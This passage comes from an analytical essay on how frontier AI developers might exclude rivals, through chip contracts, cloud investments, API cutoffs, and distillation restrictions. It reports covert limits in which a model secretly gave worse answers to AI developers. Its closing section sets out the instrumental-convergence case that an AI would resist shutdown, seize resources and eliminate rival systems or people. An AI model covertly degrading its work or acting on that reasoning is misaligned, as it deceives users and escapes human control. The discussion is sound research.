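One objection is that the incumbent and the customer can renegotiate the contract. If an entrant with a cost of 40 appears, the incumbent could cut the fee to 30 and let the customer switch, earning 30 instead of the 25 it makes by supplying the customer itself. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone undoes Aghion and Bolton's result. The result returns if the model also includes investment in the relationship between seller and buyer.

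Bolton's thesis, *The role of contracts in industrial organisation theory*, considers an incumbent seller that knows more than its customer about how likely a rival is to enter the market. The customer may infer something about that likelihood from the contract's length, so the seller may settle for a shorter contract.

Renegotiation is harder with thousands of small customers. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, studied markets where no single customer can affect whether a rival enters. They found that an incumbent can profitably keep out a rival by charging customers a fee to leave, however much more efficient the rival is.

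### The Chicago objection to exclusive deals

Chicago School legal scholars, including Richard Posner and Robert Bork, doubted that a firm could profitably exclude rivals by having customers promise not to buy from them, because customers would want more for signing than the firm would gain. Suppose each of 100 customers would lose 14 if the firm had a monopoly instead of facing competition, while the firm would earn 10 from each. The loss exceeds the gain because customers buy less at the monopoly price. Each customer would want at least 14 to sign, and the firm would pay at most 10.

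*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed that the objection can fail if an entrant needs many customers to cover its costs. The incumbent then only has to sign up enough customers to leave the entrant with too few, and it collects monopoly profits from all customers.

| Customers the entrant needs | Signatures that keep it out | Cost of full compensation | Incumbent's gain | Result |
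|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,000 | No exclusion |
| 15 | 86 | 1,204 | 1,000 | Depends on what customers expect |
| 40 | 61 | 854 | 1,000 | Exclusion pays even at full compensation |

If the entrant needs 15 customers, full compensation costs too much, but the incumbent may not have to pay it. A customer who expects the other 99 to sign also expects the entrant to stay out, so they gain nothing by refusing and even a tiny payment is enough. If customers expect one another to refuse, they all refuse and the entrant comes in. Customers would prefer that the entrant come in, but they need some way to coordinate on refusing.

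Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of this analysis in 2000 and showed that an incumbent does better if it can treat customers differently or approach them one at a time. By their reasoning, an incumbent in the 15-customer case that made its offers publicly and in sequence would not have to pay anybody, because each customer would know that if it refused, the incumbent would still find it worthwhile to sign up enough of the others.

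Experiments suggest that coordination among buyers matters. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that letting buyers communicate made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. With communication, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer buyers different terms. Replying to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed with the Chicago scholars that exclusion normally isn't profitable, and said the exceptions require "certain limited conditions".

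Frontier AI meets the condition about scale. In the earlier example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, an entrant charging $50 would need about 33 million customers to break even in its first year. But there is little public evidence that developers require business customers to use only their models, and many businesses pay for models from several companies.

### Buying a project to end it

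An incumbent can also buy a possible rival and shut down its product. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for such cases in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), which covered more than 16,000 drug projects at more than 4,000 companies. One case that prompted the study was Questcor, which had a monopoly on a drug for infantile spasms. In 2013, Questcor bought the US rights to a potential competitor and did not develop it.

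Cunningham and colleagues could compare drug projects after a purchase because the records follow a project even when its owner changes. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, or a drug project, that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than other purchased projects, though the two groups had developed similarly before. The difference was concentrated among buyers with few competitors and a long time left on their own patents, who had the most to lose from a new drug. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the FTC.

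From these patterns, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to kill a project. *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a commentary from an economics consultancy, suggests another explanation, which is that a company that already sells a similar drug may recognise a failing one sooner. The overall harm is also uncertain, since the prospect of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start drug companies.

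The estimate does not carry over to AI. No public record tracks an AI project after a larger company absorbs it. Competition weakens the motive for ending a project, and the leading AI developers have several strong competitors. Ending an AI project also gives less protection than ending a drug project, because another start-up can often try the same idea. The biggest difference is that in many AI deals, the staff are the main thing the buyer gets. Only 22% of the inventors at the acquired drug companies ended up working for the buyer, so Cunningham and colleagues could largely rule out that the buyers were after the staff.

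### Two explanations for each AI practice

AI companies use versions of all these methods, usually with a good business reason. The last column of the table lists evidence, most of it confidential, that would help distinguish such a reason from an attempt to block rivals.

| Practice | Ordinary reason | Exclusionary reason | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contracts for chips, memory and data centres | Secure supply before demand arrives | Leave rivals with scarcer or dearer supply | Whether the developer uses the capacity or leaves it idle |
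| Power contracts | Get a data centre running | Keep power from rivals | Whether the supplier promises not to serve others |
| A supplier's investment in a developer | Share in its growth and secure a large customer | Favour it over other developers, or keep it from other suppliers | Whether similar customers without the investment wait longer or pay more |
| Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff | Get scarce skills quickly | Remove a future competitor | Whether the buyer continues the work, and whether its internal documents describe a threat |
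| Customer contracts with a fee for leaving | Recover the cost of serving the customer | Make an entrant pay to win the customer | Whether the fee exceeds the supplier's loss |

### Chips, memory and power

The best official evidence about scarce chips is in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). FTC staff obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the report. One cloud company wrote that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts, and complained of hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts.

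Large customers' orders left newcomers short, at least for a time, but that doesn't show that anyone meant to exclude them. A developer that fears a shortage will order more than it needs as a precaution, which makes the shortage worse. The documents end in September 2024, so they don't cover the much larger contracts signed since.

Memory chips are perhaps the closest match to the overbuying example. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's Stargate data centres, with a target of 900,000 wafers of memory a month. Press reports put that at up to 40% of world output at the time. Memory prices rose sharply in the following months, though demand from other data-centre builders contributed. A letter of intent does not oblige anyone to buy, and a developer planning to build on Stargate's scale would have needed a lot of memory anyway. OpenAI would have gained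 from the higher prices only if it had already fixed its own price or needed less memory than its competitors.

According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival aluminium producers, without buying any power from the utilities itself. An AI developer that buys electricity and uses it is doing something quite different. Some power deals also add to the supply. For example, Microsoft's 20-year agreement with Constellation in 2024 was meant to bring a closed reactor at Three Mile Island back into service.

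*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) gives a reason heavy spending on chips might protect incumbents even if the spending turns out to be a mistake. After the telecoms crash of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived networks cheaply. AI chips may be worth little after one to three years, so a crash would leave newcomers much less useful equipment to buy. But the chips' short lifespan also makes hoarding expensive, because a developer that wanted to keep them from rivals would have to buy a new stock with every generation.

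Jing reports that SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to sell spare computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, in a deal worth $45 billion. Jing worries that SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's training plans, or raise prices and let service get worse once Anthropic depended on it. These are real risks, but a company intent on denying Anthropic computing would not have signed the deal.

### Investments by cloud and chip companies

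The FTC studied three partnerships, in which Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, which limited the investors' risk. One cloud company noted that it could use the computing equipment itself or rent it to others if its partner ran out of money.

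The deals also made it harder for developers to leave. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's systems 17 months after the partnership began. Amazon and Google design AI chips that developers can use only through their clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips would have to rewrite software to leave. At least one partnership required the developer to offer its models on its partner's cloud as soon as it offered them directly. This gave cloud customers an up-to-date product, but it stopped the developer from using a better model to attract them to its own service.

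FTC staff warned in a report that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing to favour its partner. They did not find that any had done so, and they did not assess whether the deals were legal. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part of the report speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, still wanted the agency to watch whether large technology companies were controlling AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

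Later events suggest the exclusivity was weaker than it looked. Jing recounts that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over its spending requirements and has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon, which also agreed to invest in OpenAI. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI could bargain its way out because it had become a very valuable customer, and a small developer would have less leverage.

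In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. In July it concluded that technical barriers and charges for moving data out were harming competition in cloud services by making it hard for customers to switch providers.

Nvidia invests in some of the developers that buy its chips, so it might favour them over other customers. Jing found no public evidence that Nvidia does this, but argues that its duty to shareholders would require it. That seems too strong. If Nvidia made other customers wait, it would lose sales and push them towards Google's and Amazon's chips, which could easily cost it more than its investments gained. The Center for a New American Security paper *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) makes the more cautious point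 that circular financing may add to existing concentration in chips, data centres and models.

Smaller cloud companies may be the more likely victims. Jing argues that CoreWeave and others may offer a good service at a fair price but lack the money to invest billions in a developer in return for its business.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its leaders and many of its staff without buying the company. The FTC describes three such deals from 2024. Inflection's chief executive left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Adept's left to lead an AI unit at Amazon. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI, whose chief executive became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

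The Gemini appointment is good evidence of an ordinary motive, because Google assigned the person it hired to its most important model. But the same hire can weaken a competitor, because a start-up may keep the right to use its technology and still lack the people to develop it. In September 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it, partly because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

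Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 is a harder case, because Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's for running AI models. Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion, licensed Groq's technology, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Groq continued as a separate company, and the licence was not exclusive, so others can in principle use the technology. If Nvidia builds it into its own products, that would suggest it wanted the technology. The deal would look more like the ones Cunningham and colleagues describe if Nvidia drops the technology and Groq stops developing new chips.

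However, people are hard to tie up for long. California, where most of the leading US developers are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. High pay can keep staff for a while, but it also gives them money to start their own companies.

### Could one developer exclude the others?

No developer appears to control enough of any input to shut the others out. Nvidia has the strongest position in chips, but it earns its money by selling them to all the developers. Google comes closest among the developers because it has its own chips, cloud, research staff and distribution, but it supplies computing to Anthropic, a rival, and owns part of the company.

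Customers are not securely tied up either. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* predicts that multi-year contracts and months of integration work will keep businesses with incumbents. But Google's sharp loss of API market share in 2026 suggests that many businesses can move. The prediction also relied on AI capabilities levelling off, which has not happened, and a much better model gives customers a reason to switch despite the trouble.

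Owning a coding assistant that lets users choose among several companies' models could be a more effective way to control customers. Jing notes that SpaceX has bought Cursor, which makes such an assistant and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. SpaceX may simply want a popular product that can promote its own models. Making other companies' models slower or more expensive within Cursor would be foreclosure, though those companies could still reach programmers directly.

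Several leaders could together keep a newcomer out without any agreement. Suppose a newcomer needs 5% of the available chips and four leaders each reserve 24%. Only 4% is left, so the newcomer can't enter, although no leader holds a quarter of the supply. Each leader may have ordered only what it expected to use. Chipmakers would respond by producing more, but new factories take years to build, so the shortage could last for several generations of models.

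Even a severe shortage of chips may not keep followers out. US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the best chips more tightly than any private contract could, although some chips are smuggled and developers can rent others abroad. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has still stayed close behind the leaders.

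## Why would a developer restrict who may use its models?

A developer can refuse to sell access to its model, an input that rivals may want. Selling access through an API brings in revenue, but it may also help a competitor. A customer can build a competing application on the model, use it to write the code for a rival model, or train a rival model on its answers (distillation).

Whether a developer gains by refusing a customer depends on what else the customer can buy. Suppose a customer brings in $10 million a year in profit and has a 5% chance of becoming a rival that would cost the developer $300 million. The expected loss is $15 million, so the developer gains by turning the customer away if doing so removes the threat. But if the customer can buy a similar model elsewhere, refusal may only lower the chance to 4%, and the developer would then give up $10 million to save an expected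 $3 million.

A developer can also restrict the use of its model without refusing access, by publishing less about how to adapt it, giving some customers slower service, or selling them a weaker model. Economists have recently modelled each of these approaches.

### How open to be

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, an incumbent developer chooses a licence fee and how open to make its model. Openness here means anything that makes the model cheaper to adapt, from good documentation and tools to downloadable weights. The customer is a business that turns the model into a product, such as an assistant for lawyers.

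In the first of two periods, the incumbent is the only supplier. It sets its fee and its openness, and the customer decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more. From that use, the customer learns how this particular model behaves, which makes further work on it easier.

In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model at a low fee. A customer who switches loses the benefit of its experience with the incumbent's model but can still use the tools and methods the incumbent has published. The customer stays if its experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it after switching. Openness therefore encourages the customer to use the incumbent's model in the first period but makes it easier for the customer to switch in the second.

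The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, be fully open, and let the customer leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee at first, but publish little enough that the customer stays.
- Dominate: charge the low fee from the start, so that heavy use builds up enough experience to keep the customer even though the model is fairly open.

Under both Defend and Dominate, the incumbent has to match the entrant's low fee in the second period. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the customer earns 5 per unit of use before paying the fee, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5. The paper's formulas then give these profits for the incumbent.

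| Strength of learning | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | 1.41 |

The incumbent is most secretive when customers learn a moderate amount that is specific to its model (the middle row). When they learn little, keeping them would require so much secrecy that it isn't worth the lost sales. When they learn a lot, their experience with the model keeps them from switching, so the incumbent can be open.

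Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but did not release those of Muse Spark in 2026. This looks like a move from Harvest to Defend, but differences in capability or marketing can produce the same pattern, so the paper warns against inferring a strategy from such choices. The paper also assumes that the two models are equally good. A developer with a clearly better model has less need for secrecy to keep its customers.

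### Keeping the entrant out at the monopoly fee

The model so far assumes that the entrant is sure to arrive. In an extension, the entrant faces a fixed cost of entry and sees the incumbent's second-period fee before deciding whether to enter. Defend and Dominate then work as a form of limit pricing, because the entrant stays out when it sees a fee too low to beat.

Secrecy can keep the entrant out even while the incumbent charges the monopoly fee, which limit pricing cannot do. The entrant earns money only if the customer uses its model heavily, and that depends on how cheaply the customer can adapt the model. If the incumbent has published little, adapting the model is expensive, so the customer uses it lightly and the entrant may not recover its cost of entry, even though it would win the customer.

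In the middle row of the table, if entry costs 4.5 and the incumbent sets its openness at 0.6, the entrant would earn exactly 4.5, so it would have no reason to enter. The incumbent then charges 2.5 in both periods and earns about 15.9, twice what it would get from Defend. It is also more open than under Defend, because it only has to make entry unprofitable, whereas Defend requires it to persuade the customer to stay.

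In the example, this works when the cost of entry is between about 2.8 and 7.0. If the cost is lower, the entrant comes in even if the incumbent publishes nothing. If it is higher, the entrant stays out even if the incumbent is fully open.

In the model, the only public knowledge that helps an entrant comes from the incumbent's own disclosures, which is hard to reconcile with the actual market. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on the website Hugging Face alone. A business can learn how to adapt a new model from many sources, so one leader's secrecy probably hinders an entrant much less than the example implies.

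### The openness trap

If secrecy keeps customers from leaving, a government might require full openness. In the model, such a requirement can leave society worse off, a result the paper calls the openness trap.

In the bottom row of the table, the incumbent has chosen Dominate, with a low fee and openness of 1.41. A rule that raises openness to 1.5 makes the entrant's model so easy to adapt that the incumbent can no longer keep the customer. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. The sum of everyone's profits and the benefit to users falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second.

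The trap occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. In this example, learning must be stronger than about 0.257, and the economic model's assumptions stop holding at 0.267. The trap also disappears if a little of the customer's experience is useful with the entrant's model. A coefficient of 0.005 for this transferable learning is enough, compared with 0.26 for learning that helps with the incumbent's model. Businesses that already use models from several developers probably carry over far more than that.

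The same mandate does a lot of good if secrecy was keeping the entrant out altogether. With an entry cost of 4.5, it would raise the total benefit from about 35 to about 150, after deducting that cost. A regulator would therefore need to know why rivals are absent before it could predict the effect of such a rule. Current laws in the European Union and California require disclosure of specific documents, which is much less than full openness.

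### Giving competing applications worse service

A developer that sells an application of its own has another option. It can keep supplying competing applications but give them slower answers, tighter usage limits or fewer features. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this pays. The gain in the developer's own application sales must exceed the API revenue it loses, or in symbols:

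αmS(1 − S + s) > pρη/q

On the left, α is how much an application's quality depends on the model's service, m is the developer's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the API price, ρ is the chance that a rival application is in the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rival gets. The gap in service between the developer's application and its rivals' equals the left side minus the right, divided by a number that reflects the cost of good service.

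Suppose a rival coding assistant has 100,000 subscribers, and the developer earns $4 a month from each through its API and $15 a month from each subscriber to its own assistant. If slower answers drive 10,000 people away from the rival, the developer loses $40,000 a month in API profit. It makes up that loss if at least 2,667 of them move to its own assistant. But if the rival's maker responds by sending half of its remaining traffic to another developer, the first developer loses another $180,000 a month.

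In AI, the threat of losing other companies' traffic is an important deterrent to degrading the service they receive. Besanson models a single supplier but accepts that degrading service is less attractive where software can route requests among several developers' models. Degrading service is more tempting where a product depends on one model's peculiarities. A patient developer might therefore treat other companies well while they build on its model, then let the service get worse once switching has become expensive.

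Besanson also scores the main developers, on a scale where service quality runs from 0 to 1. Google has the largest predicted gap, at 0.27, followed by OpenAI at 0.20. Anthropic's consumer business is close to zero, because about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and the API. Besanson calls this calibration illustrative, but even that may overstate its value. With the values assigned to Google, the left side of the condition can't exceed 0.16 whatever the market shares are, even before subtracting any lost API revenue. The scores therefore don't follow from the formula, though the reasoning behind it still stands.

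As of April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring its own coding assistant, Claude Code, over others that used its API. Developers had complained that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing capacity to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of capacity or a change in users' requests could look the same from outside. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a developer's own application and its API at the same time, for months, and comparing speed and errors. The comparison would be imperfect because a company's own application usually adds instructions and tools that the API lacks.

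### Terms against building competitors

The oldest restrictions are contract terms, such as OpenAI's ban on customers using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google have similar rules. Meta's Llama licence instead required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which left the weights free for almost everyone except a few other very large technology companies.

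These clauses lose a developer almost no business, since few customers want to train a frontier model. A developer would want them for purely commercial reasons, and the companies have not usually claimed otherwise. They are hard to enforce against a customer that hides its identity or works in another country. In practice, they mainly give the developer grounds for closing an account.

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal industry practice. The cutoff probably didn't slow OpenAI much, since it had strong coding models of its own.

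### Windsurf

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice, because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Windsurf made a coding assistant that let programmers choose among several companies' models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

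Neither reason concerned safety. The shortage was a believable reason to cut off a customer, but of the two, only the expected sale explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf. The shortage also meant that Anthropic stood to lose little revenue. In Besanson's condition, lost API revenue deters a developer from cutting off customers, but a developer with more demand than capacity can sell the capacity it takes from one customer to someone else. Anthropic also had a competing product to promote, Claude Code, which it had just launched.

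The cut hurt Windsurf for a few weeks. It had to find Claude capacity through other suppliers, ask users to connect their own Anthropic accounts, and promote Google's Gemini. OpenAI's purchase then fell through for other reasons. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic then restored access, which suggests it had been more worried about OpenAI than about Windsurf.

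### Access by tier

In April 2026 Anthropic began restricting access to a class of models. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Everyone else could buy the weaker Claude Opus 4.7.

Besanson distinguishes this kind of restriction from poor service. The commercial gain from restricting access grows with the capability gap between the two models and with the share of customers shut out of the better one. The gain can also last longer, because competition in the market for the weaker model doesn't erode it. Besanson put the capability gap in cybersecurity at 25% to 40% and the share of paying customers shut out at about 95%.

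Glasswing is hard to explain as an attempt to weaken other AI developers, even though those figures make it look like a promising way to favour allies over rivals. Anthropic included Google and Microsoft among the partners, published its reason for the restriction and committed to a wider release once it had suitable safeguards. Early access may still have given the partners an advantage over smaller companies outside the group.

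The wider release came on June 9, 2026, in two versions with the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to trusted partners. The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request, either an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it or the API refuses it.

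The evidence for the restriction is fairly strong in biology. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Expert graders thought such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. The sample was small and the task was beneficial, but the result gives good reason to worry about giving everyone the same help with weapons.

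The restriction also falls mainly on people who don't compete with Anthropic. In a later post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it planned to offer vetted researchers more access. By turning away drug companies, Anthropic loses sales without weakening any AI developer, which would make little sense without the safety reason. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for the next release, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

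### The hidden limits in Fable 5

One of Fable 5's restrictions targeted AI developers. The original system card said that the model would be less effective when someone asked for help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Users would see no sign of this restriction, whereas for biology and cybersecurity they would see that an older model had taken over. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the passage, which lists the methods as altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it works, and lightly retraining it.

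According to the original text, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the covert capability limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. They still caused an outcry within hours. Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. By June 11 the system card described a visible safeguard that passes affected requests to Opus 4.8 or, in the API, blocks them and gives a reason.

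Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would work on the people most willing to break those terms.

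The critics included people who usually support AI safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use talk of safety to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity but called the hidden limit on AI research a market entrenchment tactic. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier there too, and later praised it for quickly adopting one. Simon Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop refusing such requests altogether.

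Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed the reverse: the developer with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. This would address concerns about the overall pace of AI, because the leader's progress is what advances the frontier, but not Anthropic's narrower concern about developers with weaker safeguards, who would get more help under Howard's plan than under Anthropic's.

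The safety reason explains some of the policy but not all of it. A developer concerned only about weak safeguards could have exempted competitors with equally strong safeguards, much as Glasswing admitted Google and Microsoft. Anthropic instead limited everyone outside the company. Its evidence of danger was also weaker than for biology, where the restrictions responded to something the model could already do. According to the same system card, the model was still well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The June limit was therefore a precaution, and Anthropic may reasonably have wanted to act before those findings changed, as they appear to have done by November.

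The commercial reason alone would have been enough. If revenue were spread evenly across traffic, 0.03% of traffic would account for about $5 million of the $17 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Slowing a serious competitor by even a few days could be worth more than that. The system card's section on the original version is headed "competitive use safeguards", which fits a commercial motive, although the phrase may only refer to the ban on competitive use in Anthropic's terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that the company was worried about rivals, especially Chinese ones. That worry could be commercial, about safety, or both.

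Secrecy would have made the limit more effective for either purpose. A developer that sees a refusal can turn to another model, but one that unknowingly receives poor answers may build on them and lose weeks finding out what went wrong. Secrecy would also have harmed honest users caught by mistake, who could no longer tell whether a bad answer about their training code was the model's best effort. The system card elsewhere discusses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Under the hidden limit, Claude would have done a mild form of this on Anthropic's instructions.

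The limit probably didn't slow anyone down much. The hidden version lasted about two days, and developers who run into the visible version can still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The episode may have hurt Anthropic more than it helped, because it gave researchers a reason to distrust the company's models and to build open ones.

### Cursor and OpenAI

When SpaceX bought the coding assistant Cursor, OpenAI was in much the same position as Anthropic had been with Windsurf. In August 2026, OpenAI told Cursor that it would cut off access to its models in November.

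OpenAI would have had commercial reasons for this even without any concern about safety. It sells its own coding assistant, Codex, and Cursor's revenue now helps a direct competitor. Every answer that OpenAI's models give to Cursor's users also passes through software that SpaceX owns, so SpaceX could keep the answers and train on them. A contract can forbid this, but OpenAI would have trouble checking whether SpaceX complied.

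A cutoff would hurt Cursor less than an application built around a single model, because Cursor's users could choose Claude, Gemini or SpaceX's own models. The harm would be greater if Anthropic also cut Cursor off. Anthropic also has a competing assistant, but it buys computing capacity from SpaceX, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Each developer's decision depends on what else it buys from and sells to the others, and economic models of a single supplier omit these relationships.

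### The dispute over distillation

The conflict between earning revenue and holding off rivals is sharpest in distillation, because the rival pays the developer for the answers it uses to train its own model. Developers have responded by closing suspicious accounts, barring some customers and training classifiers to detect distillation. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned from China. Fable 5 also redirects requests to an older model if they look like distillation.

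In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

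Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones and distillation isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is about breaking the terms of service and using false accounts to distil models.

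Lambert, who is no defender of closed models, had a different reason to doubt the American developers' account. He argued in Interconnects in June that Anthropic had not published enough detail to make its claims fully believable, or explained why it couldn't prevent the behaviour. He guessed that the Chinese developers might be tricking models into revealing their reasoning traces, as well as buying ordinary answers. These traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, are especially useful for training. Blocking the trick completely might make the model less intelligent for everyone. If he is right, a developer has to choose between protecting its model and selling the best version of it.

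Developers would want to block distillation for commercial reasons even if copies kept the original model's safeguards. The safety argument gives a developer good reason to guard answers about viruses or computer break-ins, but little reason to guard answers about spreadsheets, which a rival would also want.

How much the restrictions slow rivals depends on how much distillation matters, and well-placed sources disagree about that. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answers, since the first answer supports tighter controls and the second gives Chinese engineers more credit.

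The public rankings show no sign of a slowdown, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than DeepSeek-R1 had been. Moonshot may have found ways around the restrictions, or it may not have needed much distillation. The lag might also have been even shorter without the restrictions.

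## Would a capable AI system try to stop rival systems?

The restrictions on Fable 5 were Anthropic's choice. An AI system with goals of its own might also have reasons to stop other systems from emerging. The argument has three premises:

- The system has lasting goals, so it still prefers some futures to others after its current task ends.
- Another capable system may appear with different goals.
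- The two systems would compete for things they both need, such as computing capacity, money or influence over people.

If all three hold, preventing the second system would help the first reach almost any goal, so prevention would be an instrumental goal.

The underlying reasoning dates to 2008, when the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used microeconomics to conclude that any system that pursues a goal efficiently has reason to improve itself, protect the goal from change, gather resources and avoid being shut down (Chin, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, 2026). For example, a program whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stay switched on during the game, because it can't win otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones. He also argued that intelligence and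 final goals are largely independent, so a highly capable system could have a trivial goal and still have reason to seek resources and security.

An AI system with these instrumental goals would have reason to stop rivals because a rival could take its resources, shut it down or change its goals. Becoming a singleton, the single decision-maker at the top level, would deal with all later rivals at once. A world government could also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. People hesitate because they disagree among themselves, are unsure of the outcome or value further gains less once they have a lot, but an AI might have none of these reasons.

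### People as a source of rivals

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the argument to people in *But why would the AI kill us?* Even if humanity were no match for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, people who had built one could build another, and the second might seriously threaten the first. Soares thinks the first system would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch forever for secret attempts to build a competitor. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

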